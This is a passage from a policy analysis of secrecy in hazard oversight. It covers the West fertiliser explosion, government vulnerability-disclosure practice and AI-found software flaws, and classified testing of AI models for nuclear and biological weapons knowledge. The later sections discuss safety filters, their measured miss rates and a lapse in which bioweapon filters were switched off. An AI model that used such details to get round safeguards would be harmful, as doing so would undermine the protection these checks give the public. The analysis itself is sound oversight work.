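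The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required any company that held a threshold amount of certain chemicals to submit a form to DHS. DHS used the forms to identify high-risk plants, then approved their security plans and inspected the plants. The West company held about 60 times the reporting threshold for ammonium nitrate but never filed, and DHS didn't know about its stock until the explosion.

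Only state and local bodies had the right information. A 1986 law requires companies to report their stocks of hazardous chemicals each year to state officials, a county planning committee and the fire department. The West company reported its ammonia every year from 2000 but included its ammonium nitrate only on the 2012 form. Even then, the county's emergency plan did not mention the site. County planners wrongly believed that an exemption for fertiliser sold to farmers applied, and the state had agreed. The exemption does not cover chemicals that a seller blends into fertiliser, and it never removed the duty to plan for an ammonia release.

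Workers at the site knew more about preventing theft of ammonium nitrate than about its fire risk. They generally knew to check that customers buying it had registered and wanted it for farming, but some had no idea that it could explode, and many of the others knew only because of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The company had given them no formal training on the chemical's hazards.

### Was secrecy to blame?

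Secrecy played almost no part in the disaster. The 1999 law restricted access to worst-case estimates, but there was no estimate for ammonium nitrate. The public could ask the state or county for the inventory forms. None of the many failures the Board described involved an official refusing to share what the government knew about the stock.

The gaps in coverage did more damage. Neither the EPA's programme nor OSHA's stricter rule included ammonium nitrate, and Texas had no statewide fire code. The Board found that employees and emergency responders understood the dangers of the ammonia, which the EPA regulated, better than those of the ammonium nitrate. This suggests that regulating ammonium nitrate would have raised awareness of its dangers. That might not have been enough, because the company's 2011 plan for the ammonia did not list fire or explosion among the major hazards.

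The company's failure to report explains why DHS knew nothing about the plant, but a report might not have prevented the explosion. The Board thought a DHS visit might have drawn attention to the storage conditions. That is possible, but DHS inspectors would have been there to check security, and DHS might not have ranked the site as high-risk. By September 2015, DHS had received more than 50,000 forms but was regulating only 3,182 plants.

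DHS could also have looked for companies that had not filed. The EPA had held the West company's plan since 1999, and DHS had used the EPA's list to choose which chemicals to regulate. DHS would probably have found the site if it had compared the EPA's register with its own forms. After the explosion, President Obama ordered the agencies to coordinate their work on chemical plants.

Information that did reach the right people had little effect. The fire department had the 2012 form, but a volunteer firefighter could not learn from a number on a form that a burning fertiliser shed may explode within 20 minutes. The department had run no drills at the site, and no rule required it to. The Board concluded that the firefighters did not know enough to decide how to respond, and that an immediate evacuation would probably have reduced the deaths and injuries.

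The Board could do little about these gaps because it can investigate accidents but cannot enforce its recommendations (The Texas Tribune, 2016). By 2016, 83 percent of the 40 Texas sites storing this kind of fertiliser were within a quarter of a mile of a home.

### The end of the chemical security programme

The DHS programme lost its legal authority on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but a motion to consider the bill failed in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* attributes the continuing lapse largely to one senator.

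The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, can no longer make companies declare their chemicals. Because new sites no longer had to report, CISA had to estimate how many it was missing, and four months after the lapse it put the number of additional sites with dangerous chemicals that needed better protection at 200 or more. DHS did not know about the site in West in 2013 because a company broke the rules, but a company with the same stock today could stay unknown to CISA without breaking any security reporting rule.

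GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the consequences in September 2026. Its report *Chemical Security* describes the loss of checks against the terrorist watchlist as the main concern of both CISA officials and the companies interviewed. CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people when the programme ended. Companies cannot do this themselves because the government does not give them the list. In this case secrecy does create a gap, as companies must decide who enters their plants without knowing who is on the watchlist.

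The auditors recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary checks, which had cost about $500,000 a year under the old programme. CISA disagreed. It offers companies voluntary advice and training through its ChemLock scheme, but it has cut back on site visits. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in 2025. There is little evidence of how much risk the lapse has added, because CISA has not assessed its effect on security and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form the auditors could review.

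### The EPA's rules in 2026

The EPA has repeatedly changed how much plants must tell their neighbours. In 2017 it required them to provide information about their chemical hazards on request. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019) removed that duty, partly because of security concerns. A 2024 rule brought back a narrower version for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. The EPA also launched an online tool in 2024 that let people look up nearby plants but left out the restricted estimates. It took the tool offline in spring 2025.

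In February 2026 the EPA proposed revising the 2024 rule, including its provisions on public information (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal in August. The argument over public access has continued through each revision. Yet the 2017, 2019 and 2024 rules all left ammonium nitrate off the EPA's list, so a warehouse like the one in West would still not have to estimate how far an explosion of its ammonium nitrate could reach.

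## Software flaws, from intelligence agency stockpiles to discovery by AI

The officials who withheld information about nuclear and chemical hazards still wanted to prevent accidents and attacks, but part of a government may want a software flaw to remain unfixed. An intelligence agency that knows of a flaw in a common program can use it to spy on the program's users until the maker fixes the flaw.

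Hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency's own government may run the same program as the agency's targets. The maker cannot fix a flaw for them alone, because the patch also reaches the targets. An agency that keeps the flaw secret therefore leaves everyone who runs the program exposed to anyone else who finds it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has reasons both to keep flaws secret and to get them fixed, because it gathers foreign electronic intelligence and also protects classified government systems.

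### Coordinated disclosure

Researchers who find a flaw usually follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker privately, give it time to write a patch, and then publish the details. Other companies that build on the software often get advance notice under an embargo, so that their customers are protected when the details come out, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The US cyber defence agency, CISA, runs a similar scheme and aims to publish at the same time as the maker and the finder, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

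No law enforces these embargoes, so they depend on trust. They also need a time limit, because a maker that faces no deadline can put off the repair. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advice on nuclear hazards does not specify a limit, but software researchers set one. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, made 90 days the norm. Project Zero (2019) reported that makers had fixed 1,867 of 1,927 flaws within the deadline or a 14-day grace period. It published the other 60 without a patch. Willis (2021) announced that the team would start waiting 30 days after a timely patch before publishing a flaw, so that users could install the patch.

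### How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

A government agency that finds a flaw has to decide whether to tell the maker at all. In the United States, agencies make this decision together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the agencies' competing interests. It dates from the Obama administration, but the government first explained it publicly on 15 November 2017, when the Trump administration released its charter, according to The Washington Times (2017). The charter covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known, and sets out these steps:

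1. The agency that holds the flaw describes it to the secretariat, names the affected products and recommends either disclosing or restricting it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, the agencies try to settle the matter among themselves.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
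5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to restrict, the board reconsiders it every year.

Ten bodies sit on the board: the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Management and Budget, and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. They consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work, taking into account whether the agency could get the same information another way. They also consider the effects on American companies and foreign relations.

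The Department of Health and Human Services has no seat, though Homeland Security can speak for hospitals. The charter also lets other agencies join a discussion if they show an interest, but health officials can't show an interest in a flaw they haven't been told about.

The NSA runs the secretariat, which keeps the records, organises the discussions and writes the annual report. This role carries no extra vote, but it gives control of the paperwork to an agency that has a great deal to lose from disclosure and probably knows more about most of the flaws than the officials voting on them.

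The charter exempts flaws from a vote if they are covered by agreements with partners or by sensitive operations. Agencies report these flaws to the board's chair instead, and the details of the exemptions are in a classified annex. A contract had already kept a flaw from a vote in 2016, when the FBI paid a company to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI said it had nothing to submit because it had not bought the technical details.

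The published figures do not show how often the government keeps a flaw secret. In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. That figure leaves out how serious the remaining flaws were and how long the NSA used the disclosed ones before disclosing them. The first official yearly count, released in early 2025, reported 39 disclosures in 2023 but not the number of flaws withheld, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

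### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that relied on a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told *The Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

- In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to release stolen NSA tools.
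- On 14 March 2017, Microsoft issued a patch for the flaw, reportedly after a warning from the NSA.
- On 14 April 2017, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- On 12 May 2017, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's 236 hospital trusts. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000. Five hospitals had to send ambulances elsewhere. The health department later put the cost at £92 million, most of it for restoring computer systems. A 2019 study by Ghafur and colleagues found no rise in hospital deaths during the attack.

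The NSA's secrecy was only part of the cause. Hospitals had had 59 days to install the patch, and the health service's technology body had warned them to do so in March and April. The auditors concluded that basic security measures would have protected them. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, far fewer computers would have been unpatched in May 2017, and the stolen tool would have been much less useful. During those years there was a gap in oversight, because hospital managers were responsible for a hazard that only a foreign intelligence agency knew about.

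### The case for keeping some flaws

Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, made the agencies' case in 2014. He wrote that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that would stop a terrorist attack, expose the theft of trade secrets or reveal even more dangerous flaws that others are using. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes a defender of the process as saying that, through disclosure, "we have given up some really exquisite capabilities." Rival governments also keep flaws secret, and they would not stop if the United States did.

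These arguments are serious, but they assume that no one else will find or steal the same flaw. EternalBlue shows that theft is a real risk. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 flaws, estimated that outsiders find about 5.7 percent of such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used different data and put the figure at 15 to 20 percent. If these rates stayed constant for five years, outsiders would find about a quarter of the flaws at 5.7 percent a year and more than half at 15 percent.

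Both estimates predate AI models that can search for flaws by themselves.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems, web browsers and encryption software. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. The members included around 50 technology and finance companies and the Pentagon, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*.

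Anthropic therefore decided who could look for flaws with the model and, at first, who could hear about them. Partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Tech Brew reports that the partners had asked for confidentiality themselves, which is understandable, since a bank gains little from telling others where its systems are weak. But the rule also shut out most bank supervisors. Regulators had been pressing privately for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, and the governor of the Bank of England asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities.

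Anthropic relaxed the rule in May. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that partners could now share findings with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Each partner could decide whether to share, so regulators still had no right to the findings.

Anthropic also wanted to give more organisations access to Mythos, but the White House opposed this on security grounds. Elly Rostoum, writing for the policy institute CEPA, says that Anthropic was in practice behaving like a regulator, and notes that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos. If so, an agency that keeps some flaws for its own use had a powerful tool for finding them, while many defenders did not. The published part of the equities charter has no exemption for flaws found by AI, but a board that disclosed 39 flaws in a year would struggle to debate thousands.

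### How strong is the evidence about Mythos?

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its Mythos model as dangerously capable, so outside checks matter. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much the model helped in finding them. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network. Both results support caution about releasing the model more strongly than they support the idea that it would uncover far more flaws than earlier tools.

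By its own count, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, by 2 November 2026. Mythos and other Claude models found the flaws, and people reviewed them before they were reported. Anthropic knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight.

That is far below the 97 percent in Project Zero's older figures, though the comparison is unfair to the maintainers, because many are volunteers and some of the reports may have been only days old. Even so, thousands of known flaws were probably still unpatched, and finding flaws faster does not help users until someone writes a patch and they install it.

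Clear disclosure rules matter more when one company knows of so many unpatched flaws. The security firm VulnCheck criticised how Anthropic handled disclosure. It pointed out that the company's policy promised to share details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first, but elsewhere said Anthropic would generally wait 45 days after a patch. VulnCheck also complained that Anthropic had not updated its public ledger of findings for the first three weeks.

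### Shorter deadlines

An embargo protects users only while attackers do not know about the flaw. If one AI model can find it, another probably can too. In May 2026 a contributor to a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026) suggested treating any flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and no longer embargoing such flaws. Another contributor pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of internet address software who seemed to agree.

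Project Zero and Anthropic have kept the embargo but shortened it. According to Hackaday, Project Zero no longer allows 30 extra days for users to install patches. Its 90-day limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 for the rest.

The reasoning is sound as far as attackers are concerned, because secrecy delays them less than it used to. But many defenders cannot install patches that quickly. In an EU survey reported by Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), 45 percent of IT service management providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Their workload is also growing. Hackaday reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in a single monthly release in October 2026 and credited AI for the volume. A 30-day deadline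 will press makers to work faster, but some flaws will become public before hospitals and utilities have patched them.

Faster rediscovery also weakens the intelligence agencies' argument for keeping flaws secret. If rivals will find a flaw within months, an agency has little time to use it for spying, and keeping it secret leaves the agency's own country exposed when rivals find it.

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

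On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 2(d) required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Working with companies that volunteer, the clearinghouse was to stop different teams from scanning the same software, confirm which reported flaws are real, and help write and distribute the most urgent patches. The order also deals with testing AI models before release.

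The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it had already begun to receive reports of flaws. Anyone can send a report, anonymously if they wish, through VINCE, an existing reporting platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Gold Eagle checks the AI-generated reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify then go through CISA's usual disclosure process, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

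The findings go first to those who can repair the software or protect systems that run it. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) lists software makers, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure companies as recipients. The public sees flaws and suggested remedies when VINCE posts them, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. It is less clear who inside the government can see a flaw before then. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained at launch how it would protect sensitive data.

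That omission is important because of the NSA's role. The order does not give the NSA a right to every report, but it also does not forbid the agency from using flaws that people submit for repair, and it does not mention the equities process. A researcher who suspects that the NSA might exploit a flaw before the maker fixes it has a good reason to report it directly to the maker.

There is little public evidence that Gold Eagle works. The launch announcement gave no figures for flaws received or repaired. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found its value still unclear. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, said that checking reports before they reach overworked maintainers would be valuable if the government did it well. But she thought the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts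 and the Treasury lacked the relationships with researchers that CISA had built. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. Thieves had already stolen one collection of hacking tools from the NSA.

Companies have their own reasons not to report flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) describes a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank reporting a flaw to Gold Eagle might expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury also contains the agency that supervises national banks, which is unlikely to reassure them. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but Cybersecurity Dive noted at the launch that Congress had renewed it only until the end of September 2026.

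Industry groups have built rival schemes. The Linux Foundation launched Akrites in June with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the security company Chainguard launched Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Several schemes give researchers a choice if they distrust the government, but also make it harder for any one body to see which flaws remain unrepaired.

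### Europe's duty to report exploited flaws

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software or connected devices sold there to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This duty took effect on 11 September 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. The Act also requires a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Makers must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

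Each report goes through a single platform to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team must normally pass the report on without delay to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. It can delay this for justified cybersecurity reasons, such as when researchers and the maker are already handling the flaw through coordinated disclosure, but only for as long as strictly necessary.

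In very exceptional cases, even ENISA receives only an outline at first. The maker can trigger this by indicating that attackers have exploited the flaw in just one country, that sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing would create an imminent high risk. ENISA can then recommend full sharing if it sees a danger to the whole EU market. The essential-interests ground is worrying in light of EternalBlue, because a government might use it to protect an intelligence operation.

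In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that it would give dozens of government bodies access to details of unpatched flaws. They feared that the details would leak and that intelligence agencies would use them. The final Act kept the 24-hour deadline.

The Act does more than Gold Eagle to ensure that a government body learns of an attack, and it sets out when that body may withhold the information. But it does not require makers to report a flaw that an AI model has found but nobody has exploited. It also would not have revealed EternalBlue while the NSA was secretly using it, because Microsoft could not have reported a flaw it did not know about.

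## Testing AI models for weapons knowledge that is itself secret

A nuclear weapon design from the 1940s would still work today, and unlike a software flaw, it cannot be made safe to publish with a patch. Governments keep such knowledge secret for decades, which makes it hard to find out whether an AI model has acquired it.

A company can test a model's knowledge of chemistry by writing questions and marking the answers itself. For nuclear weapons, only people who already know the secrets can write the hardest questions or mark the answers reliably. A company without such people may treat a confident but wrong answer as dangerous, or fail to recognize an answer that is dangerous.

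Most people who know the secrets work for governments, and the law limits what they can share. Test questions can reveal which facts matter, and grades can reveal more. If an engineer knows how the model answered a question about nuclear weapons, learning that the answer was correct gives the engineer a nuclear secret. The developer may have to decide, without seeing the questions or the detailed results, whether to release the model.

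### Why nuclear weapons data is secret from its creation

Most American secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them, but nuclear weapons data is secret automatically, or "born secret", as lawyers call it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, like the 1946 act before it, has a category called restricted data. It includes all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons and about the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, unless the government has declassified it.

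Congress first passed the automatic secrecy rule in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The rule covered important discoveries that a scientist might make in a university or private laboratory, with no official there to classify them. It also means that information stays secret if officials do nothing.

The government has applied the rule even to people who never had access to secrets. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article, based on public sources and interviews, that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

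An AI model trained on public text might combine facts in the same way. If the government's reading of the law is right, a correct answer could be restricted data even though no document contained it.

### The division of testing in October 2024

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) divided the government's testing of frontier models by subject and secrecy. It assigned the unclassified work to CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, and the nuclear tests to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

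| Body | Task under the 2024 memorandum | Classified? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Test models for cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks, but not nuclear ones | No |
| NNSA | Test models for nuclear and radiological risks | Some tests |
| NSA | Test whether models could speed up cyberattacks | Yes |
| Department of Homeland Security | Advise on classified biological and chemical tests and, through CISA, apply CAISI's guidance to critical infrastructure | Advised on classified tests |

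The Energy Department was also to set up a pilot facility for classified biological and chemical tests. Other countries can mistake such secret work for a weapons programme, so the memorandum required the agencies to plan safeguards against this.

Developers took part voluntarily. Once the NNSA received a model at a suitable level of classification, it had 30 days to complete a first evaluation. The Energy Department had to report to the president at least once a year on the test results, whether the test methods were good enough, and whether corrective action was needed, such as steps to stop a model from disclosing restricted data. The memorandum did not require anyone to publish these reports.

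The memorandum reduced the risk of an oversight gap by requiring every agency that tested a model to share the results within 30 days with CAISI, the government's main channel for warning developers. But this requirement was subject to the rules on classified information, so CAISI might have had to pass on a warning about a model's nuclear weapons knowledge without being allowed to see the full test result.

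### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The new memorandum's public text does not mention CAISI or the NNSA, or assign anyone to test models for nuclear or biological knowledge. It mostly covers getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly and making sure those systems are reliable.

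Security officials have the main roles. The NSA's director, acting for the defence secretary, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI used in national security. They were to write these "at appropriate classification levels", with publication only where appropriate.

According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter's story in the Hindustan Times, the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. This is accurate, but the passage that best fits that description is about protecting AI companies' technology from theft and copying. The cancellation of the 2024 memorandum matters more for weapons testing, because it ended the instruction to test, the 30-day deadlines and the duty to share results with CAISI.

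The NNSA can still test models if their developers cooperate, since the new memorandum does not change agencies' legal powers. A classified annex, due in early September 2026, may have assigned it this testing again. Outsiders cannot tell from the public text whether any agency must now check new models for nuclear knowledge.

### The NNSA's tests of Claude

Anthropic's work with the NNSA began before either memorandum. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in one. The experts tried to get the models to produce information that could help someone build a weapon.

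Anthropic has not published the results of the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) tests of its models for nuclear weapons knowledge. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic explained that it relies on the NNSA for this testing and does none itself. To protect sensitive information, the NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance".

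Under this arrangement, Anthropic can withhold the model or add safeguards, but it has to trust the NNSA's summary of how dangerous the model's answers are. The NNSA knows the details but cannot block the release. This may work well if the summary is clear and Anthropic takes it seriously, but the public cannot judge whether either is true.

### The 2025 filter for nuclear conversations

After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier that they could describe in public. It is an AI system that sorts conversations roughly as a spam filter sorts email. It is meant to flag signs that a user wants help with a nuclear weapon, without flagging students, doctors and people discussing nuclear policy.

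The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that let it share them with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to build the filter. Testing the filter was harder, because the NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the filter had labelled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic adjusted the filter and repeated the process.

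The filter caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and did not flag any harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it passed the other 5.2 percent of harmful prompts as benign. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 80 of the 300 prompts were harmless. The prompts that the filter missed were 5.2 percent of the harmful ones and 3.8 percent of the whole set, so about 73 percent of the set must have been harmful. A filter that wrongly flags 3.7 percent of harmless conversations would still flag none of 80 about one time in 20.

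Harmful conversations are rare in real use, so even a filter with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users have a million conversations about nuclear topics and 20 of them are harmful. A filter with the published detection rate would catch about 19. If it flagged 0.1 percent of harmless conversations, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and about 98 percent of its alerts would be wrong.

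When Anthropic ran the filter on a share of real conversations, the filter wrongly flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The filter also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic did not publish a detection rate or a false alarm rate for real traffic.

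The secrecy rules probably limit the filter too. If a phrase is suspicious only to someone who knows a secret, the NNSA may have had to leave it off the list. The test would not reveal that weakness, because its prompts came from examples the NNSA could share.

Anthropic could therefore publish how it built the filter and how well the filter scored, and it planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The classified questions and the results of the NNSA's tests of Claude stayed secret. The 94.8 percent figure is the filter's score and does not measure how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons.

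### Biology, where developers publish more

Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon is unclassified, because doctors and vaccine researchers need it and publish it. So a private company can hire virologists to write test questions and grade a model's answers without government permission. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk and about 12 pages on biology.

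Some of the most informative tests are uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people compared with the internet alone. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concluded that the company could not rule out significant help to people who have basic technical training, and Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards.

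The 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 reports scores, thresholds and the conditions of each trial. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.483, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Another trial tested how much the model helped experts with PhDs write a laboratory procedure for a difficult virus. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each procedure contained. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. It has since lowered that threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to help people more to trigger the warning.

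Anthropic's change to its own warning threshold made no difference to the outcome, because people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. Such a change invites suspicion, but readers can check its effect because Anthropic published both thresholds and the score. They can also see that people using the older Opus 4.5 did better, with 5.6 failures, but had four days for the task instead of three.

The same card has much less detail on the government's biology test, in which CAISI and other agencies spent a week checking whether Opus 4.6 could give biology experts accurate procedures and workable ideas. Anthropic described the test in two sentences and gave neither the result nor a reason for omitting it. The published material therefore comes mostly from Anthropic and contractors it chose, and doesn't include the finding of the government agencies, which have no product to sell.

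That finding would be more useful now, because the judgements are becoming less clear-cut. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and disclosed no outside assessment of that model's chemical and biological abilities.

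### Would more detail help outsiders or attackers?

Outsiders have good reason to complain that they cannot check these results. The research group Epoch AI examined developers' biology tests and found that readers could clearly interpret only the results of benchmarks, which are sets of questions that a computer marks. For the other tests, developers had not provided enough information to explain the scores. Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

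Security explains only part of why outsiders cannot check developers' test results. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined benchmarks in general in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results. The obstacles included internal testing software, the cost of computing and model settings that Anthropic does not offer to customers. Simula found similar practices at other developers. Fear of attackers would not justify most of these obstacles, though some may protect trade secrets.

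It is reasonable to fear that publishing test questions with correct answers might help people develop biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had tried to use its models for research that could have led to such weapons, according to the radio station WDBO. Publishing the answers could also ruin the test, because developers might train later models on them, even by accident.

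Scores are much less useful to an attacker. Anyone who can use a model can see how well it answers, although a score may show them which model to try first. Anthropic accepted that risk when it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Those attackers would have to steal the model or defeat its safeguards to benefit from the warning.

Some important facts have nothing to do with what a model knows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access. Test scores would not have revealed the failure, and outsiders had no practical way to find it. An attacker among the contractors could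 have used knowledge of the failure while the filters were off, so there was a case for fixing the problem before announcing it. Once the filters were on, disclosure gave attackers little help and let the public judge how carefully Anthropic had run its safeguards.

The confidential audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would suit these tests too. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outside testers often get too little time and information, and may miss dangerous abilities as a result. They accept that testers with more access could leak a model's weaknesses or misuse a version without safeguards. Their remedies include confidentiality agreements, limited accounts, and rooms where reviewers can read documents but not take them away.

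Such a review can reach a conclusion the developer doesn't want. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, received non-public material about Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. Although this review did not cover biology, the same method would work there.

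Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for secrecy because details about them, like the location of the mines in Swire's minefield example, help attackers far more than defenders. The NNSA could still say which models it has tested, whether it tested them before release and whether the developers made the changes it recommended. People could infer from a recommended change that a model was able to reveal something dangerous, so the NNSA should not disclose the recommendation until the developer has fixed the problem.

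The NNSA is already an outside check on Anthropic, but somebody also needs to check the NNSA, and auditors with security clearances could do it. The 2024 memorandum at least required the Energy Department to tell the president each year whether its test methods were adequate. The department could probably have published that statement without helping an attacker, but the requirement to write it ended in June 2026.

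## The halt to public US model assessments and the unpublished testing framework

Most of CAISI's work was unclassified, so it could publish model assessments that the nuclear testers would have had to keep secret. In June 2026, White House officials told it to stop publishing them. The administration then wrote new rules for testing frontier models before release and refused to publish the rules.

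### CAISI's work, money and staff

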